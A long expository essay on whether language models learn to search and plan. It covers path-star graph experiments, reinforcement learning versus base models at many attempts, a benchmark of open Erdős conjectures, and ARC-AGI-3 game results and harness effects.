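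Ordinary training gives the model a shortcut. When it learns to predict node 9, its input already contains the correct previous node, 25, so it only has to find the connection that starts at 25. It can find 18 from 9 in the same way. The model soon predicts these later nodes perfectly without considering the goal, so training on them no longer helps it learn to plan.

That leaves the first step, where the shortcut doesn't work because several connections start at the hub. To get this step right, the model has to trace the whole path backwards internally, and training doesn't reward a partly correct method. If each of five steps had ten possible operations, only one of the 100,000 combinations would improve the prediction.

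A trained model therefore picks an arm at random and follows it to the end without error, so with $d$ arms it is right about once in $d$ attempts. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, after further training on graphs whose paths have five nodes, including the hub.

| Arms | Random choice of arm | Ordinary training | Training with the answer hidden |
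|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

The training and test graphs had the same shape, so the models did not fail because the problems were unfamiliar. Errors did not build up along the path either. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, a small model followed paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any mistakes. When they supplied the first node of a randomly chosen arm, the models nearly always followed that arm, even if it led away from the goal. This is good evidence that the models had learned the shortcut.

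The last column shows the results when Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier parts of the answer in the model's input with a meaningless token, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph and could not look up each node from the one before. GPT-2 Large then solved most versions with short paths, and in the version where the team tracked its progress, it learned the later nodes first. But smaller models mostly failed, and so did GPT-2 Large when the path had 20 nodes. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method did not work consistently.

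Having the models write the path from the goal back to the hub was simpler and worked better. Even small models trained from scratch became nearly perfect. The models could learn the procedure when the order of the text matched the order of the reasoning. A chain of thought that works backwards before giving the answer should help for the same reason.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to other writing that requires planning. A novelist may decide on a twist first and then plant clues for it in the opening chapters. A model that learns to predict the twist from the clues may never learn to choose clues that fit a planned twist. They did not test this, and they had no results for much larger models or for ordinary text.

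### Searching larger graphs

Transformers can learn to solve the star graphs when the training data is different. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a graph of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and trained them to predict only the next node on the path. The shortcut couldn't help them, because they never had to predict the later nodes.

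How well the models learned to search depended on how the team generated the training graphs. In random graphs, the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further ahead. The team then generated graphs in which the model had to look ahead by each distance equally often and rules of thumb gave no advantage. After training on 883 million of these examples, a model with only six layers searched almost perfectly, even on star-shaped graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan had used 200,000 training examples.

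Saparov and colleagues also examined how the model did this. For each node, the model kept a record of which other nodes could be reached from it, and each layer combined these records. If one layer has recorded that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next can record that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers could in theory cover 64 steps. The model learned this real search procedure without seeing any written steps, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that next-token training teaches only imitation. Bachmann and Nagarajan had themselves allowed for this possibility, because every step of the path uses the same operation, so a model doesn't have to discover each one separately.

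However, a model trained on distances of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14, but no more. Fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better, at least within the range of sizes the team tried. Having the model write out its steps made the task easier to learn, because three layers were enough for one method at every graph size tested. Training still became harder as the graphs grew.

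The experiments show that a transformer can have trouble learning a search method from hundreds of millions of ideal examples, even when it is able to represent that method. The researchers' conclusion that future transformers will not learn to search through standard training goes too far. Their models were tiny and trained only on graphs, and the researchers accept that much larger models or a gradual increase in difficulty might help. GPT-5's play at Battleship is also evidence that some larger systems can search internally, although GPT-5 had more than next-token training.

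### Mistaking a choice for evidence

A system that learned by imitating people who knew more than it does has another problem when it explores. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of what the expert opened and found, but the records don't include how the expert knew which box to open.

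The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box an even chance of being chosen and, once the expert has opened box 1, correctly predicts a prize. But suppose the model now chooses a box itself by sampling from its predictions, and picks box 1. Because a choice of box 1 has always meant a prize there, the model predicts a prize with certainty, even though the real chance is still one half.

The mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence about the world. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize, the correct probability after choosing box $a$ is

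$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the model set $a$ itself. The ordinary conditional probability, $P(\text{prize} \mid a)$, is 1, because it uses the expert's choice as a clue to the location. Only the result of opening the box should change the model's beliefs about where the prize is.

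Something similar could happen in text. An experienced mechanic might write that a fault is in the fuel pump without mentioning the noise that revealed it. A model that imitates such reports could name the fuel pump more or less at random, then continue as if an expert had made the diagnosis. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that claims to have cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that the restaurant sells tacos, then repeats its claim when asked again.

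The problem disappears if the model can see everything that guided the expert, which helps to explain why Lampinen and colleagues succeeded. Their expert began each episode without knowing the connections and discovered them through experiments that appeared in the record, so an imitator could base its choices on the same evidence. A model therefore learns to explore better from records of people finding something out than from records of people who already know the answer.

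### Producing something original

Unlike path-finding, creative work usually has many correct answers. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues designed small tasks that imitate two kinds of creative work in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025). In the first kind, a model has to find new connections in an abstract network of facts, as people do in wordplay or research. In the second, it has to construct new patterns, as people do when they invent mathematics problems. Both require the model to settle on an idea before it writes the first token.

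In one study, next-token training led models to memorise too much and plan too little. Methods that train a model to predict several tokens at once gave more varied and original output. These methods included hiding the answer, as in the path-finding experiments, and training diffusion models, which refine a whole text in stages.

The usual way to get variety from a language model is to make its choice of each token more random, which can also make the text less coherent. Nagarajan and colleagues found that adding random noise to the input worked as well, and sometimes better. This may be because the noise determines one random idea at the start, so the model doesn't have to make a new random choice at every token. The tasks are deliberately simple, so the results are better evidence of a weakness in the training method than of how original a large model can be.

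### What has been ruled out

The only impossibility results here concern transformers that answer at once or after very few written steps. These results apply to problems of unlimited size and rely on unproved conjectures. No theorem here rules out a next-token model that searches by writing out enough steps, and small models have learned to do this in Countdown. Changing the order of the answer or the training examples removes the failure on star graphs, so that failure does not prove the task is impossible for a next-token model.

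A search is much harder for a model to learn when the text leaves out the steps. A model can still learn it, as happened on the smaller graphs, but that took an enormous number of carefully balanced examples. Ordinary text is not balanced in this way, and writers often leave out things they know.

How well pre-training teaches search depends largely on how much text shows people trying things, failing and correcting themselves. Lampinen and colleagues point to scientific articles and accounts of debugging, which describe experiments along with their results. Gandhi and colleagues believe that most training data records only the outcome. Neither team measured how common each kind of text is. Developers can add more written-out searches, but for many problems nobody has a program to produce them. Developers can instead let a model generate its own attempts and train it on the ones that succeed,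 as Gandhi's team did in the second stage of its experiment.

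## Widening a trained model's search by sampling and reinforcement learning

When Gandhi and colleagues trained their model further on its own successful searches, it solved more Countdown problems, although the only new information it received about the game was which attempts had worked. Developers can also get more out of a model without giving it new information by making its answers more varied, drawing many of them, and using a checker to pick one. All these methods start from answers the model can already produce. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever takes a model beyond those answers or only makes the good ones more frequent.

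### More variety and more attempts

The simplest way to vary a model's answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the program draws it with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At a temperature of 2, the program draws the second token 25 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 it does so about 1 per cent of the time. A high temperature lets through more unusual ideas but also more slips, because it applies to every token, including those where only one choice makes sense.

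Drawing many answers helps only if something can pick a good one. A majority vote needs no checker, but it fails when the model's favourite answer is wrong. With a set of software tests or a proof checker, one correct answer among hundreds is enough. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

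and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. In practice they draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain a correct one.

A model's average success rate is not enough to predict its pass@k, because some problems are much harder for it than others. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives results for SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If its chance had been 55.9 per cent on every task, it would have solved 96 per cent within four. It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so the extra attempts added little.

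### How the better model can fall behind

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes successful attempts more likely, but the model has no success to learn from if every attempt at a practice problem fails. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, a batch of eight contains at least one success only about 8 per cent of the time.

Suppose a base model, which has had only pre-training, has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of 70 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

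| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 56 |
| 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 100 | 63 | 70 |
| 256 | 92 | 70 |

The base model overtakes the trained one at about 120 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for someone who reads only the first answer, but someone with a reliable checker and enough money for 256 attempts would solve more problems with the base model.

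### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models with up to 32 billion weights. On mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

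A model with many attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the team read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming gave similar results, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Lack of variety explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have generated them. However, they checked this on only two competition problems.

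In distillation, a model learns to predict text written by a stronger model, in this case long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so this next-token training added solutions that reinforcement learning had not. The gain came from the training text, much as it did with the written-out searches in Countdown. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation could replace it.

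### Evidence of new abilities

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that its base model never solved, even with the most attempts they tested. The gains were largest on tasks the base model had done worst on.

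Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, looked for new abilities in a task like the letter puzzles. They first taught a model what each of several functions does to a string of letters. Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then let the model solve combinations it had not practised, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. When the model practised only single functions, it got better at those but did not learn to combine them.

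Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains. This can't be a general limit of next-token training, because Liang and colleagues used it to teach a model to solve longer chains by training on short ones with the steps written out. The content of the training examples probably matters as much as the training method. Yuan and colleagues also think earlier studies found no new abilities because they used tasks where the base model already did well when given many attempts.

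Comparisons at small $k$ are weaker evidence than they may seem. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search for information, which did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. In the worked example above, the trained model scores 56 per cent with one attempt and the base model scores 15 per cent with sixteen, yet the trained model solves no problem that the base model could never solve. *KARL* also counts prompts that the base model failed sixteen times and the agent later solved, but a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail it sixteen times in a row in 85 per cent of cases. The same doubt applies to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), where reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics.

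### Practising just beyond what the model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both stages of training to find out why such studies disagree. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, they pre-trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of various lengths and measured pass@128. They counted a solution only if every step was correct, which excluded correct answers reached through faulty steps.

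On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first attempt but never pass@128, as in the experiments by Yue's team. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve in 128 attempts, improved pass@128 both at that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues call the range of 11 to 14 operations the edge of competence. When the training problems were easier or harder, the gains in pass@128 shrank or disappeared. The model presumably solved the hardest problems too rarely to learn from them.

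Pre-training also determined whether the skill transferred to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. In one experiment, the second setting appeared in pre-training only in the simplest problems. When these problems made up 0.1 per cent of the data or less, reinforcement learning did not produce the longer solutions in that setting. With 1 per cent, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

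These results resolve much of the dispute. Yue's team tested mathematics and programming, which are well covered in pre-training, so sampling the base models many times already found most of the available solutions. The string-function experiments used tasks that pre-training had barely covered, and gave the model practice at combining what it knew. However, the word-problem experiments used tiny models, and nobody can measure the edge of a model's competence so exactly when its pre-training data is secret.

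Part of the disagreement is about words. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes calling a gain elicitation if training makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and creation if it expands what the model can reach. But it is hard to decide what counts as accessible. If a base model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem per attempt, 256 attempts will find a solution less than 3 per cent of the time, so the problem will usually look impossible. Yet with unlimited attempts, as Yue's team concedes, even random tokens would eventually produce any solution. For this reason *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass@k as a practical measure of what a base model can reach, not as its definition. Raising the chance of success from one in 10,000 to 80 per cent would matter a great deal to a user, whether it is called elicitation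 or creation.

### Skills learned separately

*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills enables a model to combine them. Models practised two skills separately, with no training problems that needed both. They often scored above 69 per cent on the separate skills but almost always failed when a problem required both. The exceptions were pairs of closely related skills, both of which the models had practised enough. The string-function experiments gave the same result for models that practised only single functions, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

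It is less clear how much experience of combining skills a model needs before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each result fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it achieved nothing, even though the model could solve each part separately. Yuan's team had apparently succeeded without such examples, a conflict that *Select and Improve* acknowledges. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, whereas practice on separate skills helps less with combinations. It therefore makes sense to train models on the combinations themselves whenever their answers can be checked.

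*OMEGA* also included problems that required a strategy the models had not practised. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on familiar problems, but accuracy on those needing a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. This is the clearest failure in these experiments, and Zhang's results suggest a reason. Rewards cannot reinforce a strategy that a model never finds while practising. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models find new strategies.

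### The same exchange in tasks with tools

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of tasks that required several rounds of tool use. The base models were given a light harness with simple instructions and lenient parsing of their commands. They did much worse than the post-trained versions on the first attempt but often overtook them by 128 attempts. One might have expected post-training to add more here than in mathematics, because base models have read much less about operating software tools.

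The table gives the percentage of tasks in each group after 128 attempts by a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights. The tasks are from WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Outcome | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6 | 30.0 |
| Never solved | 12.4 | 44.0 |

The base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, but a base version with 4 billion weights did not overtake its post-trained counterpart within 128 attempts. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models start with more of the possible solutions, so they can lose more of them in post-training.

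The comparison has some limits. The team used the special harness only with the base models, because it made the post-trained models worse, and switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning. The companies also don't fully disclose their training methods, so the losses may come from supervised examples as well as reinforcement learning.

The narrowing is at least partly avoidable. During reinforcement learning, the team used a higher temperature on tasks that were hard for the model and a lower one on easy tasks. In two environments, this improved both first-attempt performance and the number of tasks solved with many attempts, compared with a fixed temperature.

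### Better answers from an untrained model

Aayush Karan and Yilun Du showed in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) that some of the improvement on the first attempt is available without further training. Their procedure aims to draw a whole answer $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the answer's probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This favours answers that have a high probability as a whole under the base model.

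Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. It chooses the first 60 per cent of the time and then splits evenly between six solutions, so each has an overall probability of 10 per cent. It chooses the second 40 per cent of the time, and this always leads to the same solution. With $\alpha = 4$, the procedure picks the second way about 98 per cent of the time, since $0.4^4$ is much larger than six times $0.1^4$. Sampling the first step at a temperature of one quarter would pick the first way 84 per cent of the time.

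A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du had the model repeatedly rewrite its draft from randomly chosen points. The program compared the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. On mathematics, programming and science questions, this method came close to reinforcement learning and sometimes did better. It needed no checker, and the answers did not lose variety across repeated runs.

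The procedure belongs on the second rung of the ladder, many samples with selection, and it uses the model's own probabilities to select. It strengthens the view that reinforcement learning often makes good answers easier to sample. It also uses far more computation per answer, and it would not help when a model gives a high probability to a wrong solution.

Extra attempts also help little if they all follow the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave many language models open-ended requests. Each model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Switching models may therefore add less variety than expected. The study tested open-ended writing, so it does not show how often different models miss the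 same ideas in mathematics.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model that does well on published mathematics problems may have read the solutions, but an open problem has no complete solution to read. Thomas Bloom's website lists the many hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test made for the research organisation Epoch AI, which consists of 68 conjectures from this list that were all open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person found it.

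Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It could run programs and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program confirmed that the model had proved the exact statement and used only Lean's standard axioms.

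OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also does very well in games without instructions, settled 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable settled none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but doing so cost $405, which was over the budget. Because Astra's success rate is 3 per cent, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, most of it spent on failed attempts.

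One of the two problems concerns the primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 7 give the sums 3, 8 and 9, and the only primes that divide any of these sums are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that for a set of $n$ numbers, the count of such primes grows at least as fast as $\log n$. Erdős asked for a proof that it grows faster, and Astra's best proof shows that it grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

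Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra settled five conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It settled two of them in every attempt, one in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed. If each of those attempts had had a 2 per cent chance of success, at least one success would have been about 97 per cent likely. Repeated sampling helped with a few problems at the edge of Astra's ability, but most seem to have been well beyond it at these budgets.

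However, Adamczewski and Bloom found on a first reading that the model's four proofs about sums of pairs used three distinct arguments, and that its six disproofs of another conjecture also used three. So, at least on problems it could solve, the model could find several different arguments.

A Lean proof shows that an argument is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide a model's mathematical ability. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

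A model could still copy in a looser sense, by combining published ideas or slightly adapting a known method. A problem may also be listed as open when it has already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. Such an oversight is much less likely for the 68 conjectures, because mathematicians had paid a lot of attention to most of them. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that solutions to these conjectures would probably contain important new ideas, but warn that a small change to an existing method can solve even a famous problem.

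Experts have found something new in some other AI solutions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to one Erdős problem revealed a previously undescribed connection between two areas of mathematics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Quanta Magazine describes another solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. These solutions combine existing knowledge in new ways, which goes well beyond looking up an answer, but they do not show where the ability came from. Epoch AI tested finished models with tools and did not test Astra before reinforcement learning, so its result applies to the whole system.

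Selective reporting makes it hard to judge how common such successes are. In January 2026 a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent, with most successes on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. That count includes solutions by anyone using any method, so it can't be compared with Astra's 2 out of 68.

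Models do far better on research problems that mathematicians have already solved without publishing the solution. First Proof (2026) tested five systems in October on ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and expert reviewers graded the answers. Wrong answers lost points, which discouraged guessing. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that academics built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, about fifty times the cost. Only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, which makes it harder to tell which ideas were new.

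In all these tests, someone else chose the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems.

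## New games without instructions, and what memory and tools add

The models that attempted Erdős's conjectures were told what to prove. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The games therefore test the ability to notice what is unknown, choose informative actions, form a theory and plan with it, all in combination.

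### What the player sees

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private for testing commercial models and running a competition. The board is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell, or undoes the last move. Most of the rules involve only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, and some things fall or chase other things. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go", and tried to avoid anything that resembled an existing game.

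In ls20, one of the public games, the player has four arrow keys. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version with eight levels. On the first level, the player must learn to move around, discover that one object changes the shape of a key, and work out that the exit opens only when the key has the right shape. A bar shows how many steps remain, and the level restarts when they run out. The second level adds objects that refill the bar. On the third, the key's colour matters as well as its shape. By the eighth, the player can see only part of the board.

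The player sees coloured shapes, none of them labelled as a key, an exit or a bar. The only confirmation that a theory works is that the next level appears. Even this can mislead, because a player can finish an easy level by luck. Someone pressing the arrows at random would clear the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

### How people set the standard

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco, without instructions or practice. They received a fee for the session and $5 for each game they finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

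ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people in ten finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rule makes the estimate plausible.

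The rule compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. Let $a_l$ be the player's actions on level $l$, and $h_l$ the median number among the people who completed that level. The level's score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and a level the player does not finish scores zero. Squaring makes wasted actions expensive. A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. In practice, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median on a level. The cap of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. (The paper's text puts the most a level can score at 115 per cent, although the formula as printed allows 132 per cent.)

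Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the player finishes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

where the first term stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each, and a player finishes the first three in 20, 25 and 40 actions. The levels score 1, 0.64 and 0.25, and the game scores $(1 + 2 \times 0.64 + 3 \times 0.25)/15$, or about 20 per cent. The final result is the average over all the games. A low score can therefore hide a fair number of completed levels.

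ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Every exploratory move does lower the score, whereas exploring the AutumnBench grid worlds carried no penalty.

### From under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50 per cent on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.16 per cent, though there had not been time to run it at its highest reasoning setting. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, a minimal set-up that provides no tools and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored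 99.9 per cent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7, still eight times Sol's score.

Julian Togelius, who researches AI and games, and his colleagues claimed in 2026 that language models would almost certainly fail at games they had not seen. The launch scores fit this claim, but Astra's do not, at least for turn-based games on a grid. Its results are weak evidence about long commercial video games that demand quick reactions.

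The claim could still be true if Astra had practised on very similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, in which the solver infers a pattern from a few example grids. In one run, Gemini 3's reasoning used the tests' colour numbering ("Green (3)"), although the prompt neither mentioned the tests nor explained the numbers. A company could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. To guard against this, ARC Prize gave the private games different rules from the public ones, so memorising the public games should help little. But a company could still train a model on many artificial games of the same general type, and outsiders cannot rule this out for Astra.

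### How the earlier models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, to find out why models scored so badly before the summer. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, and people checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the container and which applied the paint, but it never combined the two, and it scored zero.

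Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, and spent its moves testing rules that ls20 does not have. In the sensemaking model's terms, it adopted a poor frame and then gathered evidence based on it. People playing these games also use familiar frames, which is not always a mistake, but they have to be ready to drop them.

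Finishing a level could reinforce a model's mistaken idea of how the game worked. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The level was simple enough for this theory to work. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the outlines, trying to fill them.

GPT-5.5 often had the opposite problem. In one game it correctly described how one object mirrored another's movements, but instead of using this, it went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that the model struggled to condense its observations into a theory. In a July report, OpenAI suggested that at least some of this had a simpler cause: the harness had been discarding the model's reasoning.

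### What the harness discarded

OpenAI's reasoning models write private reasoning before each reply. ChatGPT and Codex keep this reasoning in the conversation, but the official ARC-AGI-3 harness of the time deleted it after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 pictures. Some levels take a person around 50 actions. A model could therefore lose the beginning of a level, including its first experiments with the controls, before it reached the end.

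OpenAI ran the public games while keeping the model's private reasoning and using compaction, in which the model summarises old parts of the conversation instead of losing them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, which was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. Its official score of 7.8 per cent is lower than 13.3 because the private games are harder. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

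According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up, with no provider-specific settings, to keep its comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface to the models that lacked some of these features. If the interface suited one company's models better than another's, part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 came from the test conditions.

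### What the 99.9 per cent measures

By September, ARC Prize was reporting both conditions. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI did in July. The table gives Astra's scores on the private games at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
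|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW credits the harness for the results in the table, because Astra does far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The harness clearly matters more here than the effort setting, but that doesn't mean it solved the games. The adapter contains no search program, advice about games or description of the rules. It gives Astra its own earlier observations, outputs and reasoning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, but that doesn't mean a person's memory solves the game.

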